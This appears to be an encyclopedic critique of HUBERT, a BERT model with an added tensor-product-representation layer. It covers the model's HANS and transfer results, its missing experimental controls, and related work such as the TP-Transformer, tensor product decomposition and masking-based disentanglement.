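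Nearly all of HUBERT's improvement on HANS comes from one group, the non-entailment examples for lexical overlap, where accuracy rose from 8.40% to 70.02%. Moradshahi and colleagues counted this as 6,162 more correct answers, which is twice the true number. HANS has six groups of 5,000 examples, and 61.62% of 5,000 is 3,081. Their counts for the other two non-entailment groups, 144 and 540, should also be halved, to 72 and 270.

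Even so, 70% is a high score. The 100 BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained on MNLI scored between 5% and 55% on this group. One of its five sentence templates swaps subject and object, as in "Kim saw Lee" and "Lee saw Kim". Another uses passives, which none of the 100 models got right more than 4% of the time. If HUBERT+ was equally bad at passives, it must have got nearly half of the swaps right, and probably more, to average 70%. That would be evidence for the design, but the paper doesn't break the score down by template.

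One reason to be careful with HUBERT+'s jump from 8% to 70% is that it could be luck. On the subject-object swaps, the 100 BERT models ranged from 0% to 66%. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, also found that HANS scores varied widely across ten seeds while scores on standard validation sets stayed stable. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the 100 models fall into two groups, one that uses syntax on the lexical-overlap examples and one that treats a sentence much like a bag of words, and training had led the groups to separate low-loss regions of parameter space. HUBERT+ could have happened to end up in the region of the models that use syntax. Moradshahi and colleagues saw the same variance, but they ran at least three seeds and reported the best scores,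 so it is hard to say how a typical HUBERT+ would perform.

The paper notes in a parenthesis that HUBERT+ kept only the roles and fillers from the MNLI model. Under the paper's transfer design, the BERT inside HUBERT+ was therefore reset to its original weights and learned entailment from SNLI alone, whereas BERT+ kept everything it had learned from MNLI, including faulty heuristics. The paper concludes that HUBERT can combine knowledge from two datasets and BERT cannot. The result is equally consistent with HUBERT+ doing better because most of what it had learned from MNLI was discarded. Training a HUBERT on SNLI alone, with newly initialized role and filler tables, would have shown which explanation was right.

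The theory also doesn't easily explain why HUBERT scored only 8.40% before training on SNLI, when it already had its TPR layer. Moradshahi and colleagues suspected that HUBERT's extra parameters let it fit the shortcuts in MNLI more closely.

### Missing controls

The most important missing experiment is a transfer test of BERT with an ordinary added layer of the same size. BERT-LSTM, which has an added layer but no fillers or roles, appears only in the MNLI check. Without such a test, nobody can separate the effect of binding fillers to roles from the effect of putting millions of untrained parameters on top of BERT.

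It is hard to predict how a BERT with ordinary added layers would have done, because untrained layers don't always hurt on small tasks. In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) reset some of the top layers of the 24-layer BERT to random values before fine-tuning, and average accuracy on RTE rose from 69.5% to 72.6%. If a BERT with ordinary added layers had also started near 62% on RTE and gained 12 points, roles would explain little of HUBERT's gain. If it had started at 71%, the TPR layer would be the likely cause of HUBERT's poor baseline, perhaps because that layer compresses each token into 64 numbers.

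BERT could easily have had more than one transfer option too, such as carrying over only its lower layers. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, replaced different BERT layers with random weights and found that the benefit of keeping a layer's pretrained weights varied dramatically with the size of the target dataset. Choosing among several partial transfers might have removed some of BERT's small losses, as choosing among seven options may have done for HUBERT.

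Finally, the HUBERT experiments should have used more than one random seed. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four GLUE tasks and found that some starting weights and some data orders were consistently better than others on a given dataset. Using one seed for all seven combinations keeps the comparison consistent, but it doesn't show whether the same combination would come first with a different seed.

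### Does BERT really transfer poorly?

Moradshahi and colleagues concluded that BERT "cannot effectively transfer its knowledge across NLP tasks", even closely related ones. But their own table shows that BERT gained 2.53 points from transfer between MNLI and RTE, and other groups found much larger gains on the same pair.

Phang, Févry and Bowman (2018), in *Sentence Encoders on STILTs*, introduced this way of training BERT on two tasks in turn, now known as intermediate-task training. Training on MNLI first raised their 12-layer BERT's RTE score from 68.6% to 79.1%. Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, tested 33 tasks with the same size of BERT, and their RTE score rose from 60.6% to 77.6% after MNLI. Their plain BERT started slightly below HUBERT's baseline, gained 17 points to HUBERT's 12, and finished more than three points above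 HUBERT. After MNLI, it also improved on SST (by 1.6 points), SNLI (0.5) and QNLI (0.1), but lost 0.2 on QQP.

Large gains on RTE could have come from rescuing unstable training runs. Zhang and colleagues checked this with the 24-layer BERT. They traced much of the instability to a missing correction in the commonly used version of the Adam optimiser, fixed it, and retested several remedies others had proposed. Most remedies now helped less, but training on MNLI first still raised average accuracy on RTE from 69.5% to 81.8%.

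The complaint that transfer is unreliable is better supported. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, all four source tasks made the 24-layer BERT worse at CoLA, a GLUE task that involves judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. Its score fell from 62.1 to between 52.4 and 59.8. Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020), in *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, tried 110 pairs of tasks with RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT. Training on MNLI first raised RoBERTa's accuracy on RTE by 3.1 points. Training on QQP first lowered it by 2.4 points, and lowered the average score across ten target tasks by 7.1 points.

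QQP is often a poor source for transfer, but the 8.67-point loss on RTE still looks unusual for BERT. Phang and colleagues' 12-layer BERT gained 4.0 points from the same transfer, and Vu and colleagues' gained 1.1. All three groups used the same architecture, with the same supposedly entangled vectors, so entanglement alone cannot explain why only one group saw a loss. Differences in training, such as the small number of updates on RTE, are a more plausible explanation.

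## How the proposal was received and what followed

Rerunning the experiments with more seeds and a better-trained BERT would have settled much of this, but nobody appears to have published an independent reproduction. The paper leaves out some of the settings, so reproducing the results from it alone would have been hard. In the April 2021 version, 18 months after the first, Moradshahi and colleagues still promised to release their code and models "after publication".

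The HUBERT paper by Moradshahi and colleagues doesn't seem to have been formally published. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists it only as an arXiv preprint. Microsoft Research's page for the paper lists no journal or conference and links only to the preprint.

New experiments could also have filled a gap in the choice of tasks. Moradshahi and colleagues left out three GLUE tasks (CoLA, MRPC and WNLI) because accuracy on them varied by about five points in either direction. That is a reasonable concern, but CoLA is also the task that tests grammar directly. They argued that this focus on grammar made it harder for CoLA to benefit from knowledge learned on the other tasks. If the roles carry general grammatical knowledge, though, that knowledge should be most useful on CoLA.

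### The TP-Transformer

Conference reviewers assessed a related system, the TP-Transformer. *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving* (Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues, 2019) introduced it in the same year as HUBERT. The two systems are easy to confuse because both use tensor product representations and both papers have Smolensky and Gao as co-authors. However, the TP-Transformer is a Transformer with role vectors built into its attention, rather than an addition to BERT. It set a new record on a dataset of school-style mathematics problems.

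ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected the TP-Transformer paper in 2020. Its ratings were 3 ("weak reject"), 6 and 6 ("weak accept"), according to a list of submissions hosted by Ecosyste.ms. According to one online account, the paper was rejected partly because it compared its model unfairly with others. The decision isn't strong evidence against the idea. According to the same list, RoBERTa, which became one of the most widely used relatives of BERT, was rejected with three 6s, while a well-known paper on nearest-neighbour language models was accepted with the same ratings as the TP-Transformer paper.

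In an ordinary Transformer, each layer has several attention heads, and each head fetches a weighted sum of information from other tokens. The TP-Transformer multiplies what a head fetches by a role vector, number by number:

$$z^{h}=\bar v^{\,h}\odot r^{h}.$$

Here the filler $\bar v^{\,h}$ is what head $h$ retrieved, and $r^{h}$ is the role that the receiving token assigns to it.

Roles let a network distinguish expressions that contain the same numbers in different positions. Suppose a network without roles represents (1/2)/(3/4) by using one head to fetch numerators and another to fetch denominators, then adding the results. The first layer turns the two inner fractions into 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 4 = 7, and the second adds these to make 10. For (1/4)/(3/2), the intermediate sums are 5 and 5, and the total is again 10, so the network cannot distinguish the two expressions.

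Now let the first layer multiply numerators by 1 and denominators by 2, and let the second multiply them by 1 and 3. The expressions become

$$(1\cdot1+2\cdot2)\cdot1+(3\cdot1+4\cdot2)\cdot3=38,$$

$$(1\cdot1+4\cdot2)\cdot1+(3\cdot1+2\cdot2)\cdot3=30.$$

The example exaggerates the weakness of ordinary Transformers, which also multiply each head's output by learned weights and can use those weights to mark the difference. But the weights are the same for every token, while a role vector can change from one token to the next.

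HUBERT uses roles much later in the computation than the TP-Transformer does. Its TPR layer assigns a role to each token after BERT's 12 layers have already combined information from the whole sentence. In the TP-Transformer, a role labels the relation between a token and the tokens it draws on, as the network combines them. That seems a better point to use roles if the aim is to preserve who did what to whom.

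### A role table in every layer

The 2021 summarization model by Jiang and colleagues, who included Palangi, Smolensky and Gao, is closer to HUBERT than the original TP-Transformer is. In the original, each token could compute any role vector. Jiang and colleagues instead gave every layer a learned table of roles, as HUBERT had done for its single added layer, and made each token's role a weighted mix of the table's entries. They credited this method to the question-answering network of Palangi and colleagues.

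The summarization model treats fillers differently from HUBERT. HUBERT has to build every filler by mixing entries from its table of 50, whereas the summarization model uses the attention heads' output as the filler. Its roles come from a small shared set and its fillers are unrestricted, which fits the linguistic motivation better because a language has few grammatical functions and many words.

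The model also rescales each role vector in the table to length 1 before using it:

$$\hat r_n=\frac{r_n}{\lVert r_n\rVert_2}.$$

Scaling each role vector to length 1 would have helped with the tiny role entries that HUBERT needed a scaling factor to correct. A vector of 32 numbers with length 1 has a root-mean-square entry of about 0.18, however small the original entries were. Mixing several roles can still shrink the result, but not by a factor of thousands unless they almost cancel out.

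Number-by-number multiplication, known as the Hadamard product, has a cost. With Kim = (1, 2), Lee = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), as in the earlier example, the bindings are

$$\text{Kim}\odot\text{subject}=(1,0),\qquad \text{Lee}\odot\text{object}=(0,1).$$

Their sum is (1, 1). Half of each filler is gone, so neither Kim nor Lee can be recovered from the sum, whereas the full tensor product kept both. The Hadamard product contains only the diagonal of that table, so two vectors of 32 numbers give 32 numbers rather than HUBERT's 1,024, and a network can bind again in every layer without its vectors growing. Jiang and colleagues justified the shortcut by citing an earlier finding by Schlag and colleagues that a network can learn a good compressed version of the full TPR this way. The network can avoid roles as destructive as the ones in this example, but exact recovery is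 no longer guaranteed.

On several summarization datasets, the model did better than both an ordinary Transformer and the original TP-Transformer. The comparison with the TP-Transformer is more relevant to HUBERT because it suggests that restricting roles to a learned table helps, though it isn't evidence for placing that table on top of a pretrained BERT. Neither line of work was designed to test HUBERT's main claim, that roles learned on one task help with another. Moradshahi and colleagues said this question set their paper apart from earlier work on TPRs, but later researchers seem to have largely dropped it, and HUBERT's direct influence looks slight.

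### Finding roles in ordinary networks

Other researchers asked whether networks need a TPR layer. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2020), in *Tensor Product Decomposition Networks*, described a way to test this, which they first published in 2019. The researcher chooses a scheme of roles, such as first word and second word. A small network is then trained to match the vectors of an existing network that has no TPRs in its design. It learns filler and role vectors, adds up their bindings, and applies a linear transformation. If the match is close, the existing network behaves as if it used those roles.

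The outcome depended on what the existing network had learned to do. Recurrent networks that had to read a sequence of digits and reproduce it had vectors that TPRs matched very well. Four models of ordinary sentences were different. A scheme with no structure, a "bag of words", matched most of what their vectors contained, and more elaborate roles improved the match only marginally. In a bag of words every filler has the same role $r$, so

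$$\sum_i f_i\otimes r=\Big(\sum_i f_i\Big)\otimes r.$$

Only the sum of the fillers matters, so the order of the words is lost.

This is awkward for HUBERT because some of those four models had learned from entailment data, the same kind of task as HUBERT's main source. A network can evidently do quite well on such data while barely representing who did what to whom. If so, training on MNLI does little to make HUBERT's roles grammatical, and its 8.40% on the HANS examples that require word order is unsurprising. However, the four models were older and weaker than BERT, which learns a good deal of grammar before it sees any entailment data.

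More recent results suggest the opposite. Zhang and McCoy's TPRs closely matched the vectors of several current models. They call the general claim that networks represent structures as TPRs the "Tensor Product Representation hypothesis", and use it to derive and explain a range of existing methods for interpreting networks.

If this is right about BERT, HUBERT's layer has the wrong shape for unpacking its vectors. The hypothesis puts several bindings into one vector, whereas HUBERT gives each token exactly one. The difference matters mathematically. The earlier matrix for "Kim saw Lee",

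$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

has determinant 1 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −5. Any single binding of two-number vectors has determinant zero:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}s_1r_1&s_1r_2\\s_2r_1&s_2r_2\end{pmatrix}=s_1r_1s_2r_2-s_1r_2s_2r_1=0.$$

No choice of filler and role lets one HUBERT token hold that matrix. HUBERT can still spread the sentence over several tokens, with separate matrices for "Kim" and "Lee". But BERT's vector for "Kim" already includes information about the words around it. If that information takes the form of additional bindings, HUBERT has to compress them into one filler and one role or discard them. That could plausibly explain its weak baselines, but nobody has tested it.

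### Separation by masking

It is also possible to separate structure from content without tensor products. Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace did this in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers* (2021). They started from BERT and left its weights as they were. For each property of interest, they learned a mask, a pattern of ones and zeros that keeps some of the weights or hidden units and switches off the rest:

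$$W_{\text{syntax}}=W\odot M_{\text{syntax}},\qquad W_{\text{meaning}}=W\odot M_{\text{meaning}}.$$

Running the same sentence through the two masked networks produces two vectors, one intended to reflect its syntax and the other its meaning.

They tried the method on three pairs of properties: syntax and meaning, the sentiment and genre of film reviews, and the toxicity and dialect of tweets. It worked as well as, and often better than, earlier methods that trained new models to keep such properties apart. For example, they found small subnetworks in BERT that strongly encoded toxicity but only weakly encoded the writer's race.

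The masking result is further evidence against the premise that BERT's content and structure are "fully entangled". If switching off weights is enough to separate two properties, BERT must already process them somewhat separately. Masking is also much easier to check than HUBERT's roles, because the researcher specifies in advance what each part should represent and can measure whether it also represents the other property.

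To learn the masks, however, the method needs examples showing which texts are alike in one property and different in the other. HUBERT was supposed to discover the division from task labels alone, which is harder and would be more useful if it worked. Masks of this kind also don't bind anything, so a syntax vector and a meaning vector for a whole sentence don't by themselves record which word was the subject.

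### Smolensky's later work

Smolensky continued to argue that neural networks need explicit structure. With McCoy, Gao and others, he set out a general case in *Neurocompositional Computing* (2022). They argued that human-level cognition depends on both compositionality (building complex representations from reusable parts) and continuity (computing with quantities that can vary smoothly, like the numbers in a vector). They attributed much of AI's recent progress to networks, such as Transformers, that combined the two in a limited way, and expected deeper combinations to make systems more accurate, more robust and easier to understand. HUBERT fits this programme well because its discrete-looking roles are made of continuous vectors, but its experiments offer little support for the predicted gain in accuracy.

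In the later paper *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing in Transformers*, Paul Smolensky and his co-authors wrote symbolic programs and translated them into the weights of a Transformer, so they knew what every part did. HUBERT had instead added a layer in the hope that training would fill it with structure. The programs consist of production rules, which are instructions to perform an action whenever a condition holds. An appendix relates the approach to TPRs and to RASP, an earlier programming language by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav that models what Transformers can compute.

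The construction proves that a network built largely from Transformer components can manipulate symbols exactly, which weakens the case that a model like BERT needs a separate TPR layer to do so. It cannot show that training would produce such weights. The appendix includes exploratory experiments on this question, in which the researchers trained models from scratch instead of setting the weights by hand.
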